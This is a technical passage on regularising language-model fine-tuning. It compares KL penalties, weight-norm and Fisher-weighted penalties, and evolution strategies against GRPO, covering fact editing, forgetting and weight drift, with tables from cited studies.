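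Sun and colleagues tried λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and kept the value with the best validation score. A correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, so at λ = 0.3 the optimal policy favours a correct answer over a wrong one even if the correct answer is up to about 790 times less likely under the base model. At λ = 0.1 the figure is 485 million. The penalty is loose, but most of the freedom it allows is useful because the reward compares answers with known solutions.

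In the ablations on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the edits were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tested on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. All scores are percentages.

| Edit | Training method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 75.9 | 24.5 |
| Scaling factors, all layers | REINFORCE | 79.2 | 25.0 |
| Scaling factors, attention layers | REINFORCE | 76.2 | 24.2 |
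| Scaling factors, attention layers | copying written solutions | 60.5 | 18.5 |
| LoRA, attention layers | REINFORCE | 57.9 | 15.7 |
| LoRA, attention layers | copying written solutions | 77.2 | 24.1 |

None of these runs changes only the KL term, so we can't tell from them how much it helped. The tuning doesn't settle this either, because the values tried for λ included 0, and a good score could come from a run with no penalty. λ was also chosen by validation score on the training task, which favours the value that helps that task most, regardless of the harm to other abilities.

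Sun and colleagues attribute their stable training to the singular-value restriction, citing as evidence that LoRA's accuracy collapsed at the start of REINFORCE training and never recovered. But the LoRA runs may have had no penalty, because they list values of λ for the scaling factors but not for LoRA. They also trained LoRA with REINFORCE at learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.05, all well above the roughly 0.00005 they recommend for ordinary LoRA training. And the restriction didn't protect the model by itself, since training the same scaling factors to copy written solutions lowered the model's GSM8K score by 15 points.

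LoRA doesn't always collapse under REINFORCE. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used LoRA to train Google's PaLM 2 models with REINFORCE and a KL penalty, and a larger model judged the results. On one summarisation task, the judge preferred the LoRA version's summaries to those of an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 baseline 86.5 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for a version with all its weights trained. On harmlessness, the LoRA version scored 98.2 per cent and the fully trained version 96.6. These results are consistent with the KL penalty preventing collapse, but the task, the models and the learning rates were different too.

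The implementation of the penalty is also less certain than the formula. *I read the paper and code do you dont have to* (2025), an outside reader's notes on the published code, shows that the program computes the KL with a standard library function and adds it to the loss. That function normally compares complete next-token distributions, so the vanishing gradient of k1 doesn't arise. The gradient would still leave out each token's effect on later text. The direction of the KL depends on the order of the function's arguments, which the notes omit.

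### Choosing β

A fixed β is the simplest choice. If one reply is k times more likely than another under the base model, β must be at least the difference in their rewards divided by log k to keep the less likely reply from becoming the more likely one. The rewards must be in the units the search uses, because multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so if the KL term sits outside that division, the effective strength of the penalty changes from prompt to prompt even though β stays the same. In evolution strategies, the designer can avoid this by subtracting the penalty before standardising the rewards.

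Published values of β vary widely. Tang and Munos used 0.001 in one experiment, and Lambert, in slides for a course on training language models with human feedback, gives 0.05 as the current setting in an open-source training library.

Early work on language models used an adaptive β. According to Lambert, Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 chose a target for the KL and adjusted β after each update to keep close to it:

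e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β × (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 6 and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, and β rises by 2 per cent. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double. This keeps training smooth, but β will rise too slowly to stop a search that wrecks the model within a few updates. The rule also lowers β whenever the KL is below the target, so the search has more freedom until the KL reaches the target.

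The target limits only the average KL, so it doesn't rule out nonsense. In the example with the million-to-one reply, a KL of 1 allows nonsense about one time in ten, and a KL of 6 allows it nearly half the time.

A constrained search sets a limit d on the KL and maximises reward within it. The multiplier that priced network size in the pruning searches can also price KL:

β ← max(0, β + η(KL − d))

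where η is the step size. For a single prompt, the best distribution under the limit has the same form as before, π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)/Z, with β set so that the KL equals d. The designer then has to choose an acceptable amount of change instead of a price, and rescaling the reward no longer alters the answer. If the unrestricted optimum already lies within the limit, β falls to 0 and the penalty disappears.

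A search over whole edits can also enforce the limit directly by giving any edit with a KL above d a lower reward than the unedited model. The penalty should still grow with the excess, because if every edit in a batch exceeds the limit and gets the same low reward, the rewards provide no direction for getting back under it.

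## What does a norm penalty on the weights prevent?

With a norm penalty, the search maximises R − c‖δ‖², where δ is the edit, ‖δ‖² is its squared norm and c sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty requires only the weights, not prompts or runs of the edited model, so the penalty also applies to changes whose effects don't show up on the prompts used to compute an output KL. However, the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect.

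### A search KL is a norm penalty

An evolution strategy with a fixed noise scale σ starts by drawing edits from a normal distribution centred on 0. After some updates, the centre has moved to m, the mean edit. For any edit e, the log of its current density divided by its starting density is

(‖e‖² − ‖e − m‖²) / 2σ² = (2m·e − ‖m‖²) / 2σ²

where m·e multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The search KL is the average of this log-ratio over edits drawn from the current distribution. Those edits average to m, so m·e averages to ‖m‖², which leaves

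search KL = ‖m‖² / 2σ²

A search KL penalty with coefficient β is therefore a norm penalty on the mean edit, with c = β/(2σ²). At each update, it moves the centre a fixed fraction of the way back towards the base model. Halving σ quadruples the penalty for the same edit. A mean edit with a norm of 0.5 has a search KL of 12.5 when σ is 0.1, and 1,250 when σ is 0.01.

If the search also learns the noise scale, as in Sehnke and colleagues' method, changing a weight's noise scale from σ to s adds ½(s²/σ² − 1 − log(s²/σ²)) to the penalty. Halving the scale adds about 0.32 per weight, so the penalty also discourages narrowing the search.

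The starting distribution has to be centred on the base model. If Malik's MaskWorld agent begins by erasing the layer, a search KL would keep pulling it back towards an erased layer.

The search KL does limit how much the replies can change on any prompt. Suppose we draw an edit, apply it and sample a reply. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the replies this produces now and the replies it produced at the start can't exceed the search KL. But this guarantees an output KL below 0.5 only if the norm of m is below σ. In a network with a million weights, the noise in each copy has a norm of about 1,000σ, so the guarantee is useful only for mean edits about a thousand times smaller than the noise. It also applies only to replies from the noisy copies, not to replies from the model at the centre.

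### From the size of an edit to its effect

For small edits, the Fisher information matrix connects the change in the weights to the output KL. Let g(y) be the score function from the policy gradient, ∇log p(y), where p(y) is the base model's probability of reply y. The Fisher matrix is

F = E[ g(y) g(y)ᵀ ]

averaged over the prompts and over replies drawn from the base model. Each entry on its diagonal is the average squared slope of log p(y) with respect to one weight, and so measures how sensitive the outputs are to that weight.

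Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoGRA*, derive the link for a language model's next token. They scale an edit by a number a and write K(a) for the KL divergence it causes:

- K(0) = 0, because the two models are identical.
- The slope of K at 0 is −Σ p′(y), where p′(y) is the rate at which p(y) changes. This is 0 because the probabilities always sum to 1.
- The curvature of K at 0 is Σ p(y) × (slope of log p(y) along the edit)².

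The slope of log p(y) along δ is g(y)ᵀδ, so the curvature is δᵀFδ. A function that starts at 0 with no slope grows at first as half its curvature times a², which gives

output KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

Both directions of KL have the same approximation. We can test it on the yes-or-no question that the base model answers evenly, treating the probability of "yes" as the only weight. The slope of log p is then 2 for "yes" and −2 for "no", so F = 4. Moving the probability to 55 per cent gives ½ × 4 × 0.05² = 0.005, and the exact value is 0.00501. Moving it to 90 per cent gives 0.32, while the exact values for the two directions are 0.37 and 0.51. The approximation is good for small edits and gets worse as the edit grows.

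### Two weights with different sensitivities

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs two numbers. One is 10 times the sensitive weight plus standard normal noise, and the other is a tenth of the insensitive weight plus standard normal noise. Here F is the diagonal matrix diag(100, 0.01), and the approximation is exact. The table lists the change to the sensitive weight first.

| Edit | Norm | Squared norm | Output KL |
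|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 100 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |

The edits (0.1, 0) and (0, 10) change the outputs equally, but the second has 100 times the norm, so a squared-norm penalty is 10,000 times larger for it. The edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) receive the same penalty, although the first has 10,000 times the output KL.

This makes c hard to set. Suppose the designer wants the edit (0, 10), and the reward rises by 0.1 for each unit of change to the insensitive weight, up to 10 units. Under the penalty, the best change to that weight is 0.05/c, so c can be at most 0.005 if the search is to reach (0, 10). At c = 0.005, the penalty on (1, 0) is only 0.005 despite its output KL of 50, and any flaw in the reward that adds more than 0.005 for that edit would outweigh the penalty. At c = 1, the penalty on (1, 0) is 200 times higher,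 but the best change to the insensitive weight is only 0.05, so the search would return an uninformative edit.

A norm penalty is more useful when the prompts used to compute the output KL are incomplete. If they cover only the number that depends on the sensitive weight, changing the other weight by 1,000 adds no KL penalty, though it shifts the other number by 100. With c = 0.005, the norm penalty for that change is 5,000. The norm penalty limits how far any weight can move when the prompts don't test its effects, but it can't be used to identify which abilities an edit damages.

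A norm penalty also limits drift. One step in ShiftWorld can produce an edit with a norm of 3.2 (0.05 × √4,096). If four steps add up, the norm can reach 12.8 and the squared norm can be 16 times as large. A penalty on the total edit would have discouraged large accumulated edits in Malik's four-step runs. Whether it would have preserved accuracy on the retained digits depends on how sensitive that accuracy was to the weights that changed.

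### Weighting the penalty by sensitivity

The obvious repair is to replace the plain norm with ½ δᵀFδ. The full Fisher matrix is too large for most networks, since a million weights would need a trillion entries. Designers usually keep only the diagonal:

penalty = ½ Σ Fᵢ δᵢ²

where Fᵢ is the diagonal entry for weight i. To estimate it, the designer samples replies from the base model, computes the gradient of each reply's log-probability, squares the entries and averages them. This happens once, before the search. The reward can still be a black box, because the gradient comes from the base model's probabilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, note that elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method of this type for preventing forgetting, can be seen as an approximation to minimising KL.

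Keeping only the diagonal ignores how weights act together. For example, a model's output might be 10 times the sum of two weights, plus standard normal noise. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 then leaves the output distribution unchanged, but the diagonal penalty is 1. Raising both by 0.1 gives an output KL of 2, but the diagonal penalty is still 1.

Even the full matrix can be inaccurate for large edits. Suppose the output's mean is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. Changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the product unchanged, so the output KL is 0, but ½ δᵀFδ is about 33. This happens because the matrix measures sensitivity at the base model, and sensitivity changes as the weights move. The matrix also depends on the prompts the designer used to estimate it, so, like the output KL, it can miss changes on other prompts.

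Zhang and colleagues train language models with token-level policy gradients, and they avoid storing the matrix by calculating the effect of one proposed update at a time. For a sample of contexts, they measure how quickly each possible next token's score would change along the update. The predicted KL is half the variance of these rates, weighted by the tokens' probabilities at a temperature of 1. If the predicted KL is four times the allowed KL, they halve the update, because the predicted KL grows with the square of the update's size.

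They compared this with fixing the size of each update relative to the weights, running each setting twice on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test, averaged over steps 700 to 800.

| Limit on each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed relative norm | 70.3 |
| Predicted KL of 0.0015 | 63.4 |
| Predicted KL of 0.00015 | 71.0 |
| Predicted KL falling from 0.0002 to 0.00002 | 71.5 |

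The size of the limit mattered more than its type. The fixed norm worked nearly as well as the best KL limits and much better than the loose KL limit. With two runs each, a one-point gap is weak evidence that measuring KL helped.

Like PPO's clipping, these limits apply only to individual updates. If 800 updates with a KL of 0.00015 each all pushed the outputs in the same direction, the quadratic formula would give a total KL of 96, compared with 0.12 if their effects were unrelated.

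### Restricting edits to a few directions

Low-rank edits, such as the products of thin matrices that Malik's agent proposes, can make the full Fisher matrix small enough to store. For an edit with 1,000 adjustable numbers, the matrix has only a million entries. The penalty can then account for weights that act together.

Low rank alone doesn't limit the damage an edit can do. An edit that changes a single weight by an enormous amount has rank 1, the lowest rank a nonzero edit can have. A low-rank search therefore still needs a limit on the size of the edit or on output KL.

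The norm should also be computed from the product of the thin matrices, because many pairs of matrices give the same edit. If each matrix is a single number, for example, 10 × 0.1 and 1 × 1 both change the weight by 1, but the sums of squares of the factors are 100.01 and 2. A search KL on the factors has the same problem.

A rank that is too low can also exclude useful edits. When Zhang and colleagues raised the rank of each update from 4 to 256, accuracy on the mathematics test rose by 3 to 4 points, though they ran each setting only once. At rank 256, keeping the same random directions throughout training worked about as well as drawing new ones at every step (68.5 against 68.3 per cent), so a fixed low-rank restriction doesn't necessarily hold the search back if the rank is high enough.

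### KL and norm limits in fact editing

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) made an early direct comparison of the two limits in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They trained an editor network to change one fact in a language model. The editor takes a question and a new answer and outputs a change to the model's weights. Its training uses ordinary gradients through the edited model, so it isn't a policy-gradient search.

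The editor minimises the error on the new answer while keeping a measure of change below a limit. The measure is KL(base ‖ edited) on other questions in one version and the norm of the edit in the other. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, and training tightens the limit by a fifth whenever more than 90 per cent of edits succeed. De Cao and colleagues tested both versions on a model that labels claims true or false and on one that answers questions. "Other answers kept" is the share of unrelated predictions that stayed the same, and all figures are percentages.

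| Task | Limit | Edit succeeded | Paraphrases changed too | Other answers kept | Relative loss of test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | KL | 98.8 | 82.7 | 98.1 | 0.1 |
| Fact-checking | Norm | 99.1 | 99.0 | 45.1 | 35.3 |
| Question answering | KL | 94.7 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 0.1 |
| Question answering | Norm | 99.1 | 97.2 | 46.7 | 9.2 |

The norm-limited editor changed the requested fact and its paraphrases more often, but it also changed more than half of the other answers. In fact-checking, an edit that made the model give the requested label to every claim would succeed on every fact and paraphrase. If the two labels were equally common, it would also leave about half of the other answers unchanged. The norm-limited editor's scores are close to these, so its 99 per cent on paraphrases may be a sign of damage.

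The comparison favours KL because only the KL version learned from other questions, and the test measured whether answers to other questions stayed the same. The result supports using such questions where they are available, but it doesn't show how well either limit protects abilities those questions don't test. A tighter norm limit might have preserved more answers but lost some edits.

Their baselines suggest that a limit on weight changes can prevent a good deal of damage, but that it also blocks some of the wanted changes. One baseline fine-tuned all layers in the ordinary way, and another also limited the largest change to any single weight, a method from Zhu and colleagues. In question answering, the limit raised the share of other answers that stayed the same from 67.6 to 95.6 per cent, but the success rate of the edits fell from 100 to 80.7 per cent. In fact-checking, it raised the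 share that stayed the same from 87.0 to 94.1 per cent and every edit still succeeded, but the edits carried over to fewer paraphrases (83.3 per cent, down from 95.6).

The editor's structure may also have limited its performance. It builds each change from the fact's gradient, using a rank-1 scaling and a rank-1 offset. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) suggests that this restriction caused the editor to fail on a harder text-editing task.

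### Reinforced lifelong editing

An editor trained on one model can fail once earlier edits have changed that model. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, address this by treating a long series of edits as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the current model together with the next fact, the action is a change to the weights, and the agent is the editor. The reward after each edit is

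r = −(error on the new fact + λ × output KL on unrelated facts + the same losses for recent facts + η‖Δ‖²)

where Δ is the latest change to the weights. The output KL compares the current model with the original one. The losses for recent facts cover the previous ten edits, with less weight on older ones.

Li and colleagues frame the training as reinforcement learning, but they add up the rewards over the whole series and backpropagate through the losses to the editor, rather than using a score-function policy gradient. A policy-gradient search could use the same reward without backpropagating through the losses.

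The reward penalises the squared norm of each update separately, with η = 0.0001, so the total edit can grow faster than the total penalty. Twenty updates with a norm of 1 have a combined penalty of 20η, but if they all point the same way, the squared norm of the total edit is 400. Only the KL term measures the distance from the original model.

In the ablations, Li and colleagues made 20 rounds of 100 edits to each of three language models, using three sets of facts. The table shows the results, in percentages, for Llama-3-8B with and without the norm penalty.

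| Facts | Norm penalty | New fact learned | Paraphrases changed too | Unrelated facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Yes | 91.8 | 62.4 | 52.4 |
| CounterFact | No | 92.1 | 61.0 | 52.5 |
| ZsRE | Yes | 88.7 | 83.9 | 47.6 |
| ZsRE | No | 88.6 | 83.1 | 48.4 |
| FEVER | Yes | 94.5 | 91.6 | 69.0 |
| FEVER | No | 94.0 | 91.6 | 68.7 |

Removing the penalty made little difference, changing no score by more than 2.6 points across all three models. The score for unrelated facts fell in five of the nine combinations of model and data and rose in the other four, with an average fall of 0.3 points. In contrast, replacing training over whole series of edits reduced the share of new facts that Llama learned on ZsRE from 88.7 to 0.6 per cent.

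Li and colleagues credit the norm penalty with preserving the model's general abilities. After 3,000 edits with the full method, Llama scored about as well as the original on six general language tests. But the ablation table covers only edited and unrelated facts and has no figures for general abilities without the penalty. All the runs also kept the output KL in the reward, so we can't tell from them what the norm penalty would do alone. It may do little when an output KL is already present.

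### Which distance predicts forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. They trained a small network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. An answer counted as correct if it named any digit with the right parity, so a perfect score was possible with many different output distributions. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

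They repeated this with five training methods, some using policy gradients and some copying labels, for about 500 runs per method. They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict the amount of forgetting from each measurement. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ edited) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(edited ‖ base) on the new task | 0.93 |
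| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| Fisher-weighted squared weight changes | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |

Output KL predicted forgetting far better than any measure of distance in the weights. Large weight changes came with little forgetting in some runs, and small changes came with a lot in others. The table doesn't include the plain squared norm, which is the usual norm penalty. The closest substitutes are the sum of absolute weight changes and the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the change to a weight matrix can stretch an input.

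The Fisher-weighted distance did no better than the spectral norm, which is disappointing for the proposed remedy. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix on the old task, so for small edits the weighted distance should track the output KL on the same data where they measured forgetting. Many of the edits may have been too large for this approximation, though. The learning rates ranged from 0.000003 to 0.001, so the runs probably included some very large changes.

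The number and arrangement of changed weights also failed to explain why some training methods caused more forgetting than others. Reinforcement learning had seemed to change only a small share of a language model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds very small updates to zero. With 32-bit arithmetic, the models performed identically and the changes were no longer sparse. All the training methods produced full-rank changes, so rank couldn't explain the difference either.

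In a 3-billion-weight language model, KL on the new task still predicted forgetting (R² = 0.71). The weight-distance figures come only from the small network, so they are weaker evidence about large models.

An experiment with the small network supports a causal link between KL change and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the outputs least in KL and trained the network to copy them. This network forgot less than the networks trained by policy gradient, even though copying labels had previously caused more forgetting.

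These experiments measured the KL on prompts for the new task, and it predicted drops in performance on other tasks. This is some evidence that, in ordinary training, keeping the output KL low on one set of prompts also limits damage on others. The evidence is weaker for a search with a flawed reward and a KL penalty on known prompts, because that search can select edits that keep the KL low on those prompts and do damage elsewhere.

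Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions and with a pass-or-fail reward, policy gradient converges to the successful policy closest in KL to the starting one, even with no penalty. Their policy chooses outputs, and the proof doesn't cover evolution strategies, where the policy chooses edits. It assumes a finite set of choices and a policy that can succeed every time, but a normal distribution over edits always gives some probability to edits that fail. If the same tendency held for evolution strategies anyway, it would favour a small search KL, and therefore a small norm, but the output KL could still be large.

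## How much of the change in the weights is noise?

Evolution strategies change every weight at every update, including weights that have no effect on the reward. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) derived a formula for how far this moves a language model's weights and compared it with real training runs. The formula implies that almost all of the distance between the trained and base models is random drift.

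### A random walk

Write εᵢ for the noise in copy i of N, and Zᵢ for that copy's reward after the usual rescaling to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The update to the weights is

step = (α/N) Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

If the reward doesn't depend on the weights at all, the copies still score slightly differently by chance, and the rescaling stretches those differences to the usual size. The search then takes a full-sized step, even though the scores contain no information about which weights are better.

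The length of that step follows from the variance of a sum:

- For a single weight, Σ Zᵢεᵢ is a weighted sum of N independent standard normal numbers. Its variance is ΣZᵢ², which equals N because of the rescaling.
- Multiplying the sum by α/N multiplies its variance by α²/N², which leaves α²/N per update.
- Steps at different updates are independent, so their variances add up to α²T/N after T updates.
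- Adding this over all d weights gives the expected squared norm of the edit:

expected squared norm = α²Td/N

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which has about 4.02 billion weights, for 100 updates on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They used α = 0.00075 and N = 30. The formula gives a squared norm of about 7,540, or a norm of 86.8, and they measured 87.3. They then trained the same model on three more tasks in turn, with 100 updates each, and did the same with GRPO.

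| After training on | ES norm, predicted | ES norm, measured | GRPO norm, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula has no adjustable parameters and doesn't use the task or the reward. In separate runs of 500 updates, the squared norm grew 3.6 per cent more slowly than predicted in Qwen and 2.4 per cent faster in a Llama model with 3.2 billion weights. The exceptions were the normalisation weights, which rescale the activity between layers and make up a tiny share of the total. In many layers, their changes grew quickly and then levelled off, as happens when the reward depends on a weight and keeps it from drifting.

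### The useful part

A real reward changes in at least some directions. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) considers a reward that rises steadily in one direction and has no measurement error. The expected movement in that direction is α per update, while the typical sideways movement is α√((d − 1)/N). With Hoy and colleagues' settings, the useful movement is 0.00075 per update and the noise is 8.7.

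Useful steps add up faster than noise because they point the same way. After 100 updates with a constant useful direction, the useful movement is 0.075 and the noise is 87, so the ratio of noise to useful movement has fallen from about 11,600 to about 1,160. The useful part is only about a millionth of the squared norm of the change in the weights, yet this search raised the model's accuracy on Countdown from 20.5 to 75.1 per cent.

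Comparing the ES and GRPO edits gives some independent evidence. Hoy and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.0001 between them after training on Countdown. That is roughly six times the 0.000016 typical of two random directions in a space this large, but the ES edit still moved only about 0.9% as far as GRPO's did in the direction of GRPO's edit. The two methods reached similar accuracy by largely different changes, and some of GRPO's movement was probably unnecessary too.

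Dailey and colleagues explain how a search can learn from so small a signal. They trained models with 7 billion weights on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. For most of the training, nearly every noisy copy scored worse than the model at the centre, yet the centre still improved. In a space with billions of dimensions, all the copies are almost exactly the same distance from the centre, so that distance lowers their rewards by about the same amount. Rescaling the rewards subtracts this shared loss, and the copies that then score higher tend to be those whose noise happened to point in a useful direction.

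Their result also suggests that the landscape does not stay flat during the search. Random noise barely changed the base model's average reward, but by the hundredth update, noise consistently lowered the average reward. The search can correct such losses on the task it scores, but it has no signal for correcting them on other tasks.

The shape of the ES changes is also close to what noise would produce. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, the stable rank of the change to each matrix (its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm) averaged 1,100 for ES and 60 for GRPO. Pure noise in a 2,560 by 10,000 matrix has a stable rank of about 1,100. The ES changes were also less sparse. After training on Countdown, only 3.8 per cent of them were smaller than 0.00001, compared with 88 per cent for GRPO. This difference is harder to interpret, because Shenfeld and colleagues traced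 the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning to 16-bit rounding.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, tested how many of the weight changes made by ES a model needs. They reset the smallest changes to zero, then progressively larger ones. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had removed most of the changes, then fell noticeably. They conclude that the improvement comes from a small set of larger changes.

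The sizes of those larger changes don't distinguish them from the noise, though. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the 7.4 per cent of changes above 0.0015 held 38 per cent of the squared norm, close to the 36 per cent that the largest 7.4 per cent of draws from a normal distribution would hold. So the surviving changes look like the tail of the same random walk. They should still contain more of the useful part than a random selection of the same size, because a push in a useful direction makes a large change in that direction more likely.

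### A search KL of 1.7 billion

Hoy and colleagues used σ = 0.0015, so the edit after Countdown has a search KL (the squared norm divided by 2σ²) of

87.3² / (2 × 0.0015²) ≈ 1.7 billion

The output KL on Countdown puzzles was about 0.2, less than the 0.38 that GRPO caused with a far smaller edit. (Both are medians over three runs, measured as KL(edited ‖ base).)

The search KL is so large because it sums a small contribution from every weight. The typical weight moved by 0.0014, or about 0.9σ, which contributes 0.42, and over 4 billion weights this adds up to 1.7 billion. At this size, the search KL is useless as an upper bound on the output KL. Capping the search KL would mostly limit noise, since an edit with GRPO's norm of 1.00 has a search KL of only about 220,000.

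The size of the noise that ES adds to each copy also helps explain why the drift did so little. That noise has a norm of σ√d, or about 95, and the copies still had to work well enough for their scores to be informative. The centre had moved slightly less than this distance after 100 updates, and 1.8 times the norm of the noise after 400.

### Pulling the weights back

A norm penalty can limit the drift by moving the centre a fraction λ of the way back to the base model at each update. On a flat landscape, the variance v of each weight's change then becomes

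(1 − λ)² v + α²/N

The first term is what remains after the pull, and the second is the new noise. The variance stops growing when the two add up to v:

v = α² / (N(1 − (1 − λ)²))

Without the pull, each of Hoy and colleagues' updates adds 75.4 to the squared norm, which gives a norm of 174 after 400 updates. With the pull at λ = 0.01, the squared norm levels off at 75.4/0.0199, or about 3,790, and the norm after 400 updates would be about 62. The effect of the pull is calculated from their model of ES, not measured in an experiment.

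The pull also reduces useful changes. If the reward keeps pushing in one direction, a pull with λ = 0.01 reduces useful movement by 37 per cent and noise by 34 per cent over 100 updates, so the edit is smaller but the proportion of noise in it doesn't fall. The pull helps more in a long run, after the model has learned the task, because the reward can then replace useful changes that the pull removes while the total drift stays under the cap.

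The designer also has to apply the pull directly to the weights. If the code instead subtracted the norm penalty from each copy's reward, the search would have to estimate the direction back to the base model from the same 30 noisy copies. The rescaling would also limit the expected movement in that direction to about α, or 0.00075 per update. At a norm of 87, that movement would lower the squared norm by at most 0.13 per update, while the noise adds 75.4. By the same calculation, the drift wouldn't level off until the norm reached about 50,000. Increasing the penalty coefficient wouldn't help, because the rescaling removes the reward's overall scale.

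### What the drift damages

After each of the four tasks, Hoy and colleagues tested the model on two benchmarks that were not part of the training. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and IFEval checks whether replies follow instructions such as a length limit. All scores are percentages.

| After training on | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
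| None | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| BoolQ | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

On MMLU, ES lost 3.7 points over the four tasks and GRPO gained 0.8. On IFEval, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The MMLU result is stronger evidence because that test has 14,042 questions and a sampling error of about 0.35 points. IFEval has 541 prompts and a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so both IFEval changes could easily be due to chance.

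After Countdown, both methods had the same MMLU score, although the norm of the ES edit was 87 times that of the other method's edit. The damage appeared only in later tasks, while the norm grew from 87 to 173.

The output KL on the other tasks also differed. The table shows how much each stage of training changed the model's answers compared with the previous stage. Each entry is the median of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

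| Trained on | Measured on | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Countdown | 0.200 (0.187–0.232) | 0.381 (0.293–0.454) |
| Countdown | Chemistry | 0.137 (0.116–0.143) | 0.012 (0.000–0.115) |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.080 (0.067–0.088) | 0.009 (0.003–0.010) |
| Mathematics | Chemistry | 0.313 (0.272–1.276) | 0.010 (0.000–0.019) |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 1.100 (0.106–3.062) | 0.117 (0.072–3.738) |
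| Chemistry | BoolQ | 0.096 (0.086–0.127) | 0.038 (0.028–4.431) |

All twelve off-task medians, including those not shown here, were higher for ES. But GRPO had occasional runs with much larger shifts than any ES run, such as the 4.431 on BoolQ. Hoy and colleagues divided the off-task KL by the on-task KL in each run. This ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, with standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.11. With three runs each, the difference between the averages is only a little larger than its standard error.

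One experiment tested whether the damage came from what ES had learned or just from the size of the edit, by moving the model's weights along the ES edit, the GRPO edit and random directions. Accuracy on the two held-out benchmarks fell in much the same way along the ES edit as along a random direction. It fell more over the same distance along the GRPO edit, but that edit is only about a hundredth as long as the ES edit. This suggests that much of the damage under ES comes from noise and would occur whatever the task was.

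Such damage is a side effect rather than reward hacking, since losing knowledge of history or law doesn't raise the score on Countdown. It doesn't lower the score either, so a more accurate reward for Countdown wouldn't prevent it.

Averaging the two models' weights gives results that support the same explanation. Hoy and colleagues mixed the ES and GRPO weights in different proportions, and accuracy on the four tasks stayed close to or above a straight line between the two models' scores. An equal mixture halves the ES noise, so the model's accuracy evidently didn't depend on that noise.

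### Why other studies report different ratios

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found more serious damage. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 Countdown puzzles, using the same ES method and, separately, GRPO. Accuracy on HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations, fell by about 10 per cent from its best level under ES and stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 updates, the norm of the weight change was about 1,000 times larger under ES than under GRPO. They acknowledge that the forgetting result comes from one small model and one prior task.

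The random-walk formula suggests that ES drifted about as far in Abdi and colleagues' smaller model as in Hoy and colleagues' larger one, even though the ratios were 1,000 and 87 after the same kind of task. Abdi and colleagues used α = 0.0005 and N = 30, which gives a norm of about 79 after 500 updates on 1.5 billion weights, close to the 87 in the larger model. A ratio of 1,000 then implies that their GRPO edit had a norm of about 0.08, compared with 1.00 in Hoy and colleagues' study.

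Most of the disagreement is therefore about how far GRPO moved. Abdi and colleagues trained GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.001), while Hoy and colleagues switched the penalty off. The learning rates may also have differed, since Hoy and colleagues used 0.00001 and Abdi and colleagues don't report theirs. The penalty also makes the forgetting results harder to compare, because it restrained GRPO but not ES.

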